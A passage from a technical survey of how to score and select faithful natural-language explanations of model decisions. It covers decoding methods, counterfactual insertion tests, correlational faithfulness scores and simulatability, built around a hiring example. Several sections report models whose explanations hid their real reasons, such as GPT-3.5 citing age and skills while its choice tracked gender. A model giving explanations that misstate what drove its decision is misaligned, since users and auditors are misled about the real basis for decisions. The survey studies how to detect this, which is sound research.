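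Each extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one, so long texts tend to be less probable than short ones. Stahlberg and Byrne traced the empty translations to this bias by setting a minimum length. The same bias tends to make complete explanations less probable, because they are longer. C names two reasons in 15 words, while A1 names one in nine. If both factors contributed to the rejection, C would be the best of the six candidates, even though it has the lowest probability.

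A common correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which amounts to comparing the average probability per token. Counting words as tokens again, A1 averages $0.20^{1/9} \approx 0.836$ per word and C averages $0.08^{1/15} \approx 0.845$, the highest of the six. From the same set of probabilities, greedy decoding selects B2, exact search selects A1, grouping by meaning selects B1, and length correction selects C. These four explanations contain three different sets of reasons, although the hiring model is the same throughout. Kuhn and colleagues observe that length correction works well in practice but has little theoretical justification so far.

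Very probable text can also be badly written. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that crowdworkers' ratings of generated responses rose with probability up to a point and then fell. The most probable texts tended to be repetitive or nonsensical. The paper calls this the likelihood trap, but it doesn't occur in every task. Wiher and colleagues found that people and automatic measures favoured high-probability text in translation but disfavoured it in story writing.

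Explanations seem closer to translation in this respect, since raters in the GPT-3 experiment by Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues accepted greedy explanations more often than sampled ones. The main problem with the most probable explanation is therefore probably not poor prose. A well-written A1 would pass any test of this kind while still giving the wrong reason.

### Scoring the reasoning and the answer together

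Several methods keep the generator's probabilities but combine them differently. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, sample several chains of thought for a problem, typically six, and score each chain $r$ with its answer $y$ by

$$\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid r, x).$$

The first term is the log-probability of the reasoning. The second measures how probable the model makes the answer when given the finished reasoning and an instruction to state the final answer. The system returns the chain with the highest sum. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 53.33%, against 46.33% for a majority vote among the same number of samples. At least one of the six chains was right for 72.80% of the problems, so a better selector could have raised accuracy much further.

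Leang and colleagues were looking for correct answers, and their candidates can have different ones. If all the candidates explain the same prediction, the formula loses most of its point. By the rules of probability,

$$p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid r, x) = p(r, y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y).$$

With $y$ fixed, $p(y \mid x)$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking by the sum is the same as ranking by $p(r \mid x, y)$, which is maximum-likelihood decoding again. The match won't be exact in practice, because the extra instruction changes the second term and a language model's probabilities under different prompts may be inconsistent. But there is no reason to expect the differences to favour faithful candidates.

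Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether this kind of confidence depends on the reasoning at all. They generated ten chains of thought per question with three open models on five benchmarks, then selected chains by three confidence measures, which included average log-probability but not the PiCSAR sum. They then disrupted the links between steps and repeated the selection. In one version, the scoring model computed each step's probability without seeing the earlier steps. In others, they shuffled the steps or scored the chains with a model of only half a billion parameters. If the measures depended on how the steps fit together, accuracy should have dropped sharply.

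Hiding the earlier steps or shuffling the steps changed average accuracy only slightly. Hiding them lowered it from 51.77% to 49.98% for Qwen and from 32.02% to 29.70% for Llama, and barely affected Phi. Shuffling lowered accuracy by about two points for Qwen and Llama and raised it from 32.35% to 34.58% for Phi. Kim and Kim conclude that the measures mainly capture fluency and familiar patterns.

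The evidence is a little weaker than Kim and Kim suggest. They put the average loss below 1% in the text, but their tables show larger losses, up to five points when the small model did the scoring for Qwen. Some of the stability also reflects Qwen's high accuracy. Its selected answers were right on 95.6% of one mathematics benchmark, and any selector will look robust where nearly all ten samples are right. Kim and Kim also propose a corrected measure, which subtracts the score computed without the links. They report a small gain from it in the text, but their results table puts it slightly behind the uncorrected measure on all five benchmarks when nothing is disrupted. The results still support the narrower finding that these measures can pick out correct answers about as well when much of the logical structure is missing. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a chain's steps support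 one another, and even weaker evidence that they produced the answer.

### Contrasting one probability with another

A system can compare probabilities instead of adding them. Wang, Wang and colleagues began *SCOTT* by reading 100 explanations that GPT-3 had written for given answers. They found that 42% offered no new information and 37% did not justify the answer. Another model, using greedy decoding, was asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries and wrote that the back "is not a fruit".

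Their remedy, contrastive decoding, favours tokens that become more probable because of the answer. At each step, it computes

$$G(e_t) = \log \frac{p(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t})}{p(e_t \mid x, y', e_{<t})},$$

where $y'$ is a wrong answer or a blank, and picks the token with the highest value of $p(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t}) + G(e_t)$. Words that would have been just as likely with another answer gain nothing from $G$. With a wrong answer as the contrast, the strawberry explanation became one about needing the spine to support the body.

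Wang and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. Annotators judged 100 explanations for yes-or-no questions. They found that 48% of the greedy explanations supported the answer, compared with 58% when the contrast was a blank and 63% when it was a wrong answer. The share with new information rose from 65% to 82%, though the grammar was slightly worse. On all four datasets, the contrastive explanations also helped a separate model more in working out the right answer.

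This is a substantial improvement in how well explanations support an answer, but the answers came from the datasets, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-NeoX had such reasons for its own answers. In the hiring case, the contrast would be between "reject" and "accept". A lack of experience and an employment gap are both more natural to mention after "reject" than after "accept", so $G$ would raise the A and B candidates alike.

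In the other half of SCOTT, which bears more directly on faithfulness, Wang and colleagues trained smaller models to write an explanation and then answer. One model learned from human-written explanations by maximum likelihood alone. Replacing half the tokens in its explanations at random lowered its accuracy on everyday-life questions by only 1.1%, so its answers hardly depended on the explanations. Another model learned from contrastive explanations and was also trained to give a wrong answer whenever the explanation argued for one. The same replacement lowered its accuracy by 61.0%. Both models could write fluent explanations, so the difference came from their training.

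Other methods use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable a text becomes given some context. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it to correct for competition between different wordings of the same answer. They divide each answer's probability given the question by its probability in a generic context. A rare phrase like "U.S. of A." is improbable in both, so its rarity roughly cancels out. On one science quiz, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. The gains depend on the format, though. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found that the correction generally lowered accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the answer choices. They also note that PMI penalizes answers that fit many questions.

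Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, apply the idea to chatbots that answer from a document. With $d$ for the document, $h$ for the conversation so far and $r_t$ for the next token of the reply, their method, PMI-Decode, maximises

$$(1-\alpha) \log p(r_t \mid d, h, r_{<t}) + \alpha \log \frac{p(r_t \mid d, h, r_{<t})}{p(r_t \mid h, r_{<t})}.$$

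The first term is ordinary likelihood, the second rewards tokens that the document makes more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In one of the paper's examples, a driver whose car insurance lapsed during military service asks for help, and the document sets out the procedure. Decoding by likelihood alone returned a stock reply, found in around 1,800 of the training examples, that there was no relevant information, while PMI-Decode returned the procedure.

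Human judges rated its replies as faithful to the document more often than standard ones. But the weight on PMI must be small. On one dataset, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no restriction on the choice of tokens, more than half of the replies contained grammatical errors. Nandwani and colleagues therefore restricted the choice to tokens that were already fairly probable.

A version for explanations could compare the probability of each candidate with and without the application in the prompt. This would lower the scores of stock reasons, which a generator offers for almost any rejection. If "not enough experience" is such a reason, A1 and A2 would fall relative to the B candidates, which would be an improvement here. But if a model does reject most applicants for lack of experience, the stock reason is the faithful one, and the correction would wrongly lower its score. A separate use of probability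 ratios is to measure how strongly an explanation supports its answer.

### Why beam search helps with summaries

One result seems to support choosing high-probability text. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of generating summaries of news articles: greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. Beam search generally produced the most faithful summaries and nucleus sampling the least faithful. On one dataset, beam search scored 84.23 on an automatic fact-checker, greedy decoding 69.61 and nucleus sampling 54.05. On the other, all three scored between 21 and 24 on the same checker, with greedy decoding slightly ahead, though beam search still scored best on most other measures.

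A summary, though, has to be faithful to the article, which is part of the generator's input. A model that has learned to summarise gives higher probability to words that the article supports, so random departures from those words tend to introduce errors. For the same reason, beam search should be less likely than sampling to misdescribe the application, for example by wrongly giving the applicant a three-year gap. But it does not help the explanation describe how the hiring model reached its decision, because nothing in the generator's input describes that.

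Another of Wan and colleagues' findings may carry over better. As they widened the beam, the list of candidates included more faithful summaries, but the most probable one, at the top of the list, improved only slightly. Reranking the list with a combination of faithfulness measures improved the output, but the choice of measure matters. They describe an earlier attempt by other researchers in which reranking with a natural language inference model increased the number of unfaithful summaries at the top by 3%.

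### The case for the most probable explanation

That failure is one argument for keeping the most probable explanation as the default. Choosing by a poor faithfulness score can be worse than using no score, and the most probable explanation has at least tended to read well. It also takes less computation. Greedy decoding generates one explanation, while choosing from 20 requires generating and scoring all 20, and some scores require many more runs of the model.

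Greedy decoding also has the advantage of being repeatable. It involves no random draws, so in principle the same application gives the same explanation each time, and an auditor can check what the applicant was told. Sampling several explanations without a fixed rule for choosing among them would let a company pick whichever one suited it. For example, the company's lawyers might much prefer A1 if the applicant's gap had been maternity leave.

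These are good reasons to want a fixed procedure, but greedy decoding isn't the only one. A company could commit in advance to a number of samples, a random seed and a scoring rule, and an auditor could repeat that too. Greedy decoding can also be manipulated, because whoever writes the prompt can change which explanation it produces. And a repeatable procedure can repeat the same error: it would give every applicant with a gap the false explanation that she lacked experience. Greedy decoding does cost less, and for low-stakes uses that may be reason enough to choose it.

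It is harder to say how much faithfulness is lost by using the greedy explanation by default. The most useful experiment would take a current language model, fix its predictions, and compare its greedy explanation of each one with the top-scoring explanation from a pool. It would also need to judge them by a measure that wasn't used in the selection, because if the greedy explanation is in the pool, the selected one can never do worse on the score that selected it. None of the experiments above does quite this. SCOTT compares greedy explanations with contrastive ones, but on how well they support a correct answer. Wang and Atanasova chose from 20 samples, but by how typical each one was. *MaNtLE* comes nearer because it compares greedy and selected explanations, but its generator is a model built to explain other classifiers.

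## Scoring explanations by changing the input

A generator's probabilities show what it tends to write. Finding out what the hiring model responds to requires changing the application and running the model again, as in the two edits to the applicant's gap and experience. Several faithfulness scores quantify this kind of experiment by comparing whether a change to the input altered the prediction with whether an explanation mentions what changed.

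### The counterfactual test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test, on which most later scores build. The word-insertion test that Wang and Atanasova used is a version of it. An explanation fails this version if inserted words change the prediction and the explanation of the new prediction contains none of those words.

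In one of the original examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", because not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" changes the model's answer to "contradiction", which it explains by saying "A man is not a tall person". This explanation fails because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

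Atanasova and colleagues looked for such words with two programs. One inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The other was a language model trained to fill in missing words so that the text would fit a given label, and they had it insert words to fit a label other than the predicted one. Each program tried four positions in the input and four insertions at each. They tested four configurations of T5, an early Google language model, all trained on human-written explanations. The configurations differed in whether one model wrote both the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation depended on the answer. The table gives the range across the four configurations, with both programs combined.

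| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction | Inputs where the new explanation also omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 61–67% | 31–37% |
| CommonsenseQA | 57–67% | 49–59% |
| Picking the sentence that defies common sense | 58–63% | 43–52% |

An input counts against the model if any insertion exposes an omission, so a longer search would probably raise these percentages, and a low percentage could mean that the search was weak. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful. No configuration was consistently more faithful than the others.

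Some of the insertions are also very odd. One turned "Nobody hates paying taxes" into "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", and another produced a "semi-formal drummer". The strangeness of such a sentence may affect the prediction, and it is then unclear what a faithful explanation would look like. An inserted word can also work indirectly, by making the model attend to some other part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but they suspect it is rare and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway, because inserting it changed the prediction. That seems right for the blue suit, which conflicts with the black one in the premise, but less convincing for the drummer.

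### Rebuilding an input from the stated reasons

Another test in the same paper starts from the explanation. If an explanation gives the real reasons for a prediction, those reasons should be enough to produce it. A procedure $R$ therefore builds a new input $r = R(x, e)$ from the reasons in $e$, and the explanation counts as unfaithful if the model's prediction for $r$ differs from $y$.

Turning free text into an input is the hard part. For natural language inference, Atanasova and colleagues relied on templates that many explanations follow, such as "Just because X does not mean Y". A program takes X as the new premise and Y as the new hypothesis. In one case, the model answered "neutral" and explained that people talking does not mean they are having a chat. Given the rebuilt input, with the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment".

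For the common-sense task, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. One model correctly selected "He went to a lawyer to cure his sickness" as the sentence that defies common sense, and gave the explanation that lawyers do not treat people. It then selected the explanation as the one that defies common sense when the choice was between that and the lawyer sentence. They found no workable procedure for CommonsenseQA.

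On the common-sense task, between 22.7% and 40.3% of explanations failed, depending on the configuration. For natural language inference, the program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs, and between 7.7% and 9.7% of all explanations failed, which is about a fifth of those it could test. The running text gives a failure rate of up to 14% for this task.

This test helps choose between explanations because it checks the explanation of the original prediction. In the hiring case, A1 gives two years' experience as the reason for the rejection. The model should therefore reject an application with two years' experience and no gap, but it accepts it, so A1 fails. B1 passes because the model still rejects an application with the gap and six years' experience. C also passes because the original application has both features and the model rejected it.

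The rebuilt applications need sensible values for everything the explanation leaves out. If the application rebuilt from B1 contained only an 18-month gap, the model might reject it for being nearly blank.

### Counting mentions of things that didn't matter

Neither the reconstruction test nor the rule behind the counterfactual test can distinguish B from C. The counterfactual rule applies only to changes that alter the prediction. Here the only such change is removing the gap, which both B and C mention. A candidate explanation that repeated the whole application would do equally well.

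Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating its input word for word as the explanation. They also objected to treating an insertion's impact as all or nothing. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may change the prediction and count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not count, although the shift is far larger.

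Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) deals with both problems. It measures the impact of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after it, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the change is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. In one example, a text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" gave a distance of 0.7, and the model's new explanation was that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny.

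For insertion $i$, let $I_i$ be this distance and let $m_i$ be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the ordinary correlation between them over many insertions:

$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(I_i - \bar I)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)^2}},$$

where a bar marks an average. A positive score means that explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. A model that mentions inserted words without regard to their impact should score about zero, however many it mentions.

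Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on three Llama 2 models, with random insertions that another language model had screened for naturalness. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model, explaining after it answered, show how far the tests can disagree:

| Task | Unfaithful by the counterfactual test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| CommonsenseQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
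| Picking the sentence that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The CommonsenseQA explanations are the most faithful of the three by the older test but the least faithful by the CCT. The prompts for that task contained long human explanations that justify the right option and argue against the wrong ones. The model imitated them and repeated much of each question. It therefore mentioned most inserted words whether or not they mattered, which gave it the same advantage that C had over B, on a large scale.

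### Verbosity, phi-CCT and F-AUROC

The CCT needs the probability of every possible answer, which companies often don't reveal for their models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore proposed a simpler version. Let $d_i$ be 1 if insertion $i$ changes the model's top answer and 0 otherwise. The phi-CCT is

$$\phi\text{-CCT} = \mathrm{corr}(m, d),$$

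the same correlation with a yes-or-no measure of impact. It brings back the all-or-nothing treatment of impact, but in practice this matters little. Across the experiments in the study, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%.

With both quantities reduced to yes or no, an explanation works like a diagnostic test for influence. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influential insertions that explanations mention, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uninfluential ones that they mention. The original counterfactual test measures only the TPR. If $k$ is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of uninfluential ones, then

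$$\phi\text{-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR})\,\big(k(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) + (1 - \mathrm{FPR})\big)}}.$$

The score therefore depends on $k$, which is largely a product of how the researchers chose their insertions. Suppose a model writes either concise or comprehensive explanations, with these invented rates:

| Style | TPR | FPR | phi-CCT with $k = 1$ | phi-CCT with $k = 0.01$ |
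|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Comprehensive | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The comprehensive style scores higher when half the insertions are influential, and the concise style scores higher when hardly any are, even though the explanations behave identically in both columns. Usually, few random insertions are influential. On the common-sense task, only 1.4% of them changed the top answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, and that model scored as more faithful on both correlations when it was told to be concise.

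F-AUROC removes the dependence on $k$ and takes account of several styles at once. Siegel and colleagues ask the same model for explanations under five length instructions, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction. Each setting yields a point with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. They draw the tightest convex outline around these points and the corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and take its area. If the upper edge of the outline runs through $(f_0, t_0) = (0,0)$, then $(f_1, t_1)$ and so on to $(f_J, t_J) = (1,1)$,

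$$\text{F-AUROC} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} (f_j - f_{j-1})\,\frac{t_j + t_{j-1}}{2}.$$

The minimum, 0.5, means mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 means they identify it perfectly. The two invented styles together give about 0.81 for any $k$.

The study tested 75 models from 13 families on three tasks, with 20,000 insertions per task. Of the 75 models, 41 were trained to follow instructions. Larger models within a family were generally more faithful. Every measure rose with accuracy on the tasks, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely.

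Siegel and colleagues caution that on common-sense tasks, the reason a person would find natural is often also the one that leads to the right answer. A capable model could therefore score well by writing plausible explanations that don't reflect how it made its decision. The results may not carry over to cases where a model's real reason is one that people would disapprove of, which are common in hiring.

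### From scoring a model to scoring one candidate

None of these scores, as it stands, can show whether B1 or C is more faithful, because a correlation over thousands of inputs describes a model as a whole. A phi-CCT of 0.4 for the hiring model would suggest how far to trust its explanations in general, but it would apply equally to all six candidates.

The other obstacle is that the counterfactual test and its successors score a new explanation written for the changed input. If someone inserts "enthusiastic" into the application and the model accepts her, the test checks whether the explanation of the acceptance mentions enthusiasm. The six candidates explain the rejection, and none of them could have mentioned a word that wasn't in the original application. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) also objects that a model's explanations of changed inputs may not show how faithfully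 it explains the original.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) scores each example individually. An explanation gets 1 point if it mentions an inserted word that changed the prediction, or leaves out one that didn't, and the score is used as a training signal. But the score is based on one insertion and a newly generated explanation, so it has the same problem.

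Matton and colleagues tested explanations by changing information already in the question. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as each person's age or gender, and rewrite the question with one concept altered or removed. They sampled 50 responses to each version. For every concept $c$, they estimated its effect on the answers, $\mathrm{CE}_c$, and how often the explanations implied that it mattered, $\mathrm{EE}_c$. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between $\mathrm{CE}_c$ and $\mathrm{EE}_c$ across its concepts.

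In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When only the genders were swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations discussed what the men were doing. But their wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, 0.64 compared with 0.03 for what they were doing. Without the references to wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid such questions when they mention social identity, a reason its explanations never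 gave.

GPT-4o scored −0.34 on that question, but the 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28 because a correlation across three concepts is very unreliable. To make the estimates more reliable, Matton and colleagues pool information from the other questions in the dataset. Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and the more capable GPT-4o scored 0.56. This reverses the trend in the 75-model study, though the intervals overlap widely. The result fits the worry that scores on common-sense tasks overstate how faithful capable models are.

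Even this score belongs to a model answering one question, since $\mathrm{EE}_c$ averages over many explanations. To rank candidates, a system needs a list of edits to the input, fixed in advance, and has to check the same candidate against every one of them. With $K$ edits, let $d_j$ be 1 if edit $j$ changes the prediction, and let $m_j(e)$ be 1 if candidate $e$ gives the edited feature as a reason. A simple score is the share of edits on which the two agree:

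$$F(x, y, e, M) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[m_j(e) = d_j\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the applicant, there are two edits:

| Candidates | Gap removed: model accepts | Experience raised to six years: model still rejects | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | gap not mentioned: no match | experience mentioned: no match | 0 of 2 |
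| B1, B2, B3 | gap mentioned: match | experience not mentioned: match | 2 of 2 |
| C | gap mentioned: match | experience mentioned: no match | 1 of 2 |

The score ranks B above C and C above A. A correlation would not work here because C mentions both features, so one of the quantities never varies and the correlation is undefined.

This procedure also takes little compute, because the values of $d_j$ depend on the model and the application but not on the candidate explanation. With ten edits and 20 candidate explanations, the hiring model needs only ten extra runs, and the remaining work is reading the explanations. If the model's decisions vary from run to run, it will need more runs, since otherwise a chance reversal would look like an effect of the edit.

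Class imbalance is a problem here too. Suppose that, of ten edits, only removing the gap changes the prediction. A vague candidate such as "Other applicants were stronger" mentions none of the ten features and matches on nine. C also matches on nine, because it is right about the gap and wrong only about experience. To fix this, we can score the edits that change the prediction separately from those that don't, then average the two scores. C then gets 1 for the influential edit and 8/9 for the others, or 0.94 overall, while the vague candidate and one that lists every feature each get 0.5.

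The list of edits has to be fixed in advance because whoever chooses the edits can determine which explanation scores best. The company's lawyers, who preferred A1, might test a gap of 15 months instead of no gap, and ten years' experience instead of six. If the model still rejects her after the first change and accepts her after the second, A1 matches on both edits and B1 on neither. Both sets of results would be true of the same model, because whether the gap mattered depends on what it is compared with.

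### What counts as a mention

The table above assumes that the features each candidate explanation gives as reasons can be identified. Most of these studies identify them by matching words, sometimes after reducing words to their stems. A program that looked for "gap" would find it in B1 but not in B2, which says she was "out of work for a year and a half", or in B3, which calls it a "break". B2 and B3 would drop to one match out of two, the same as C, only because of their wording.

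Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations by hand to see whether their program was missing paraphrases and found no such cases. But their models were small and imitated short human explanations, and the words the program searched for had just been added to the input. Modern language models rephrase much more freely. Cheah and colleagues warn that their matching may miss synonyms and so underestimate how often explanations mention an influence.

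Word matching also makes the opposite mistake. It would count both "The gap in her employment played no part" and "We rejected her because her gap was too short" as mentioning the gap, because both contain the word. A simulator that had to predict the model's decision on the edited application would do badly using either explanation.

A language model could judge the mentions instead. Matton and colleagues instruct one to decide whether an explanation implies that a concept influenced the answer. Siegel and colleagues tried something similar for the 75-model study, but early results suggested that it was not straightforward and might introduce other kinds of errors, so they went back to matching words. If there are only a few edits and candidate explanations, a person could read the explanations and judge the mentions.

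### Edits that change too much, and causes that hide each other

Random insertions remain awkward even after screening. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues kept the 20% that a language model judged most natural. In the later study, they checked such a selection by hand, found many of the sentences still highly unnatural, and kept only 5%.

Having a language model rewrite the input gives more natural text, but it can change more than it should. Matton and colleagues list an error in which GPT-4o, asked to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, also swapped their genders. In another, it deleted an ultrasound finding from a medical question that went on to ask about "this adnexal mass". If the answer changes after edits like these, nobody can tell which difference caused it.

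The hiring example has this problem too, because removing an 18-month gap from an employment history changes other details. Either the applicant worked during those months, which gives her three and a half years' experience, or she started her career later, which changes her graduation date and perhaps her apparent age. The edit in the example keeps her experience at two years, so it must have moved some dates. A careful test would close the gap in more than one way and check whether the results agree.

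Single edits can also miss causes. Suppose a different hiring model rejects anyone with a gap of over a year and also rejects anyone with under three years' experience. The applicant has both problems, so the model still rejects her if only the gap is removed or only her experience is raised, and neither feature appears to matter. C, the only complete explanation, matches on neither edit, while "Other applicants were stronger" matches on both. Siegel and colleagues list such redundant reasons among the limits of one-word insertions.

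Changing both features together would reveal the problem, because the model would then accept her. Matton and colleagues likewise suggest changing several concepts at once when they are correlated. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, so a system could test every pair but probably not every combination. Testing the combinations that the candidate explanations suggest is a sensible compromise. C names two reasons, so the list should include an edit that changes both.

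### Acting on the stated reason

Explanations of rejections often identify something that was missing, which allows an especially direct test of supplying it and seeing whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026) ran this test in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The "candidates" in the title are possible answers to a question, such as films or people, rather than job applicants or explanations, but the same logic applies to "Two years' experience is too little for this job".

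The models received a question and a short profile of each of four or six options. They chose one, then named an option they had ruled out and stated what its profile lacked. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose one film and wrote that it had ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director died in 2010, and asked again. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. That sentence was false, but the model's stated reason for ruling out the film was only that its profile lacked such a fact.

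Any added text could disturb the model and cause a switch like this, whatever the text says, so Rastogi ran four controls. One added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile. Two more added the relevant and irrelevant sentences to an option the model had not mentioned. The last repeated the original question unchanged, and all 1,264 choices stayed the same.

With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four options, the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Only the missing fact did so in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. This result held after correction for multiple tests and when Rastogi left out any one model. The counts were 32 and 15 with six options, and 10 and 6 with three other models, but neither of these results held after the correction.

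The strongest result was unrelated to the sentence's content. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected option alone in 36 cases and to the unmentioned option alone in nine. The option a model names as rejected is often its second choice, so a small disturbance there may be enough to change the decision. The relevant sentences also fitted their profiles better than the irrelevant ones. In the third of cases where the two were closest in fluency, the advantage of the missing fact shrank and was no longer significant.

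The study gives weak evidence that stated reasons matter. Rastogi says it remains unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A reader could reject those explanations without running any test.

Rastogi also found that the program that read the models' answers had wrongly recorded a rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. Without a correction for this error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

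The control, an irrelevant sentence, is the part of the design most worth copying. In the hiring case, the evidence for the B candidates comes from one edit to the applicant's employment history. A matching control would reword the same part of the history but keep the gap. If the model also accepted her after this change, the first edit would no longer be a reason to prefer B1.

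## Scoring explanations by how well they predict the model

The scores based on edits check only whether an explanation gives an edited feature as a reason. They ignore the rest of the explanation, so "a gap in her employment" and "a gap of more than a year" get the same score, although only the second suggests that a six-month gap would be acceptable. A fuller test is to have a reader predict the model's answers after reading the whole explanation. Researchers call this reader a simulator, which can be a person or another model, and they call an explanation's usefulness to the simulator its simulatability.

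The usual score is the difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}.$$

The subtraction removes credit for answers that were easy to guess. If a simulator predicts 80% of a model's answers without help and 85% after reading the explanations, the explanations add five percentage points.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

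In the simplest version, the simulator predicts the answer that the explanation is about. An explanation can reveal that answer without giving a useful reason for it, so a simulator can do well without learning anything about the reasons. For example, anyone who reads "She was turned down because she was unsuitable" will predict a rejection. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They don't regard it as a fault in itself, and they estimate that human-written explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 97% of the time in natural language inference.

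Their correction first hides the input and checks whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking. For example $i$, let $k_i$ be 1 if the explanation leaks and 0 otherwise. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the simulator is right when it sees both input and explanation, and $b_i$ be 1 if it is right from the input alone. With $n_0$ non-leaking and $n_1$ leaking explanations, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is

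$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} (a_i - b_i), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1).$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other ten lower it by 20. The plain gain is 7 points, but the LAS is −5.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Hase and colleagues tested explanations from several T5 systems, using another T5 model as the simulator. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator predicted 92.31% of the answers with one system's explanations and 90.11% with human-written ones. But that system's explanations had an LAS of −1.31, compared with 14.73 for the human explanations. The best system, which wrote a separate explanation for each possible answer, much as NILE does, had an LAS of 10.32.

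The two groups count equally, so if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score. The score also depends on the choice of simulator. Three of the paper's authors acted as the simulator on 600 examples. Their judgements about leakage agreed fairly well with the T5 simulator's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but the gains for individual examples agreed less well (0.29).

More basically, this version can't choose between A1 and B1. On a single example the gain can only be 1, 0 or −1, and a simulator that reads the application with either explanation will predict a rejection, so the two tie. Sorting them by leakage doesn't help, because both reasons point towards the answer and leakage doesn't show which one the model used.

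### Predicting the answers to other questions

A simulator can separate A1 from B1 if it has to predict the model's decisions on other applications. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability. In their procedure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read an explanation and write new questions whose answers a reader should be able to infer from it. A simulator then predicts the explained model's answer to each question, or marks it as impossible to infer. Finally, the explained model answers the questions.

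Let $C^{*}$ be the set of questions for which the simulator could infer an answer, $h_e(x')$ its prediction for question $x'$ after reading explanation $e$, and $M(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of predictions that turn out to be right:

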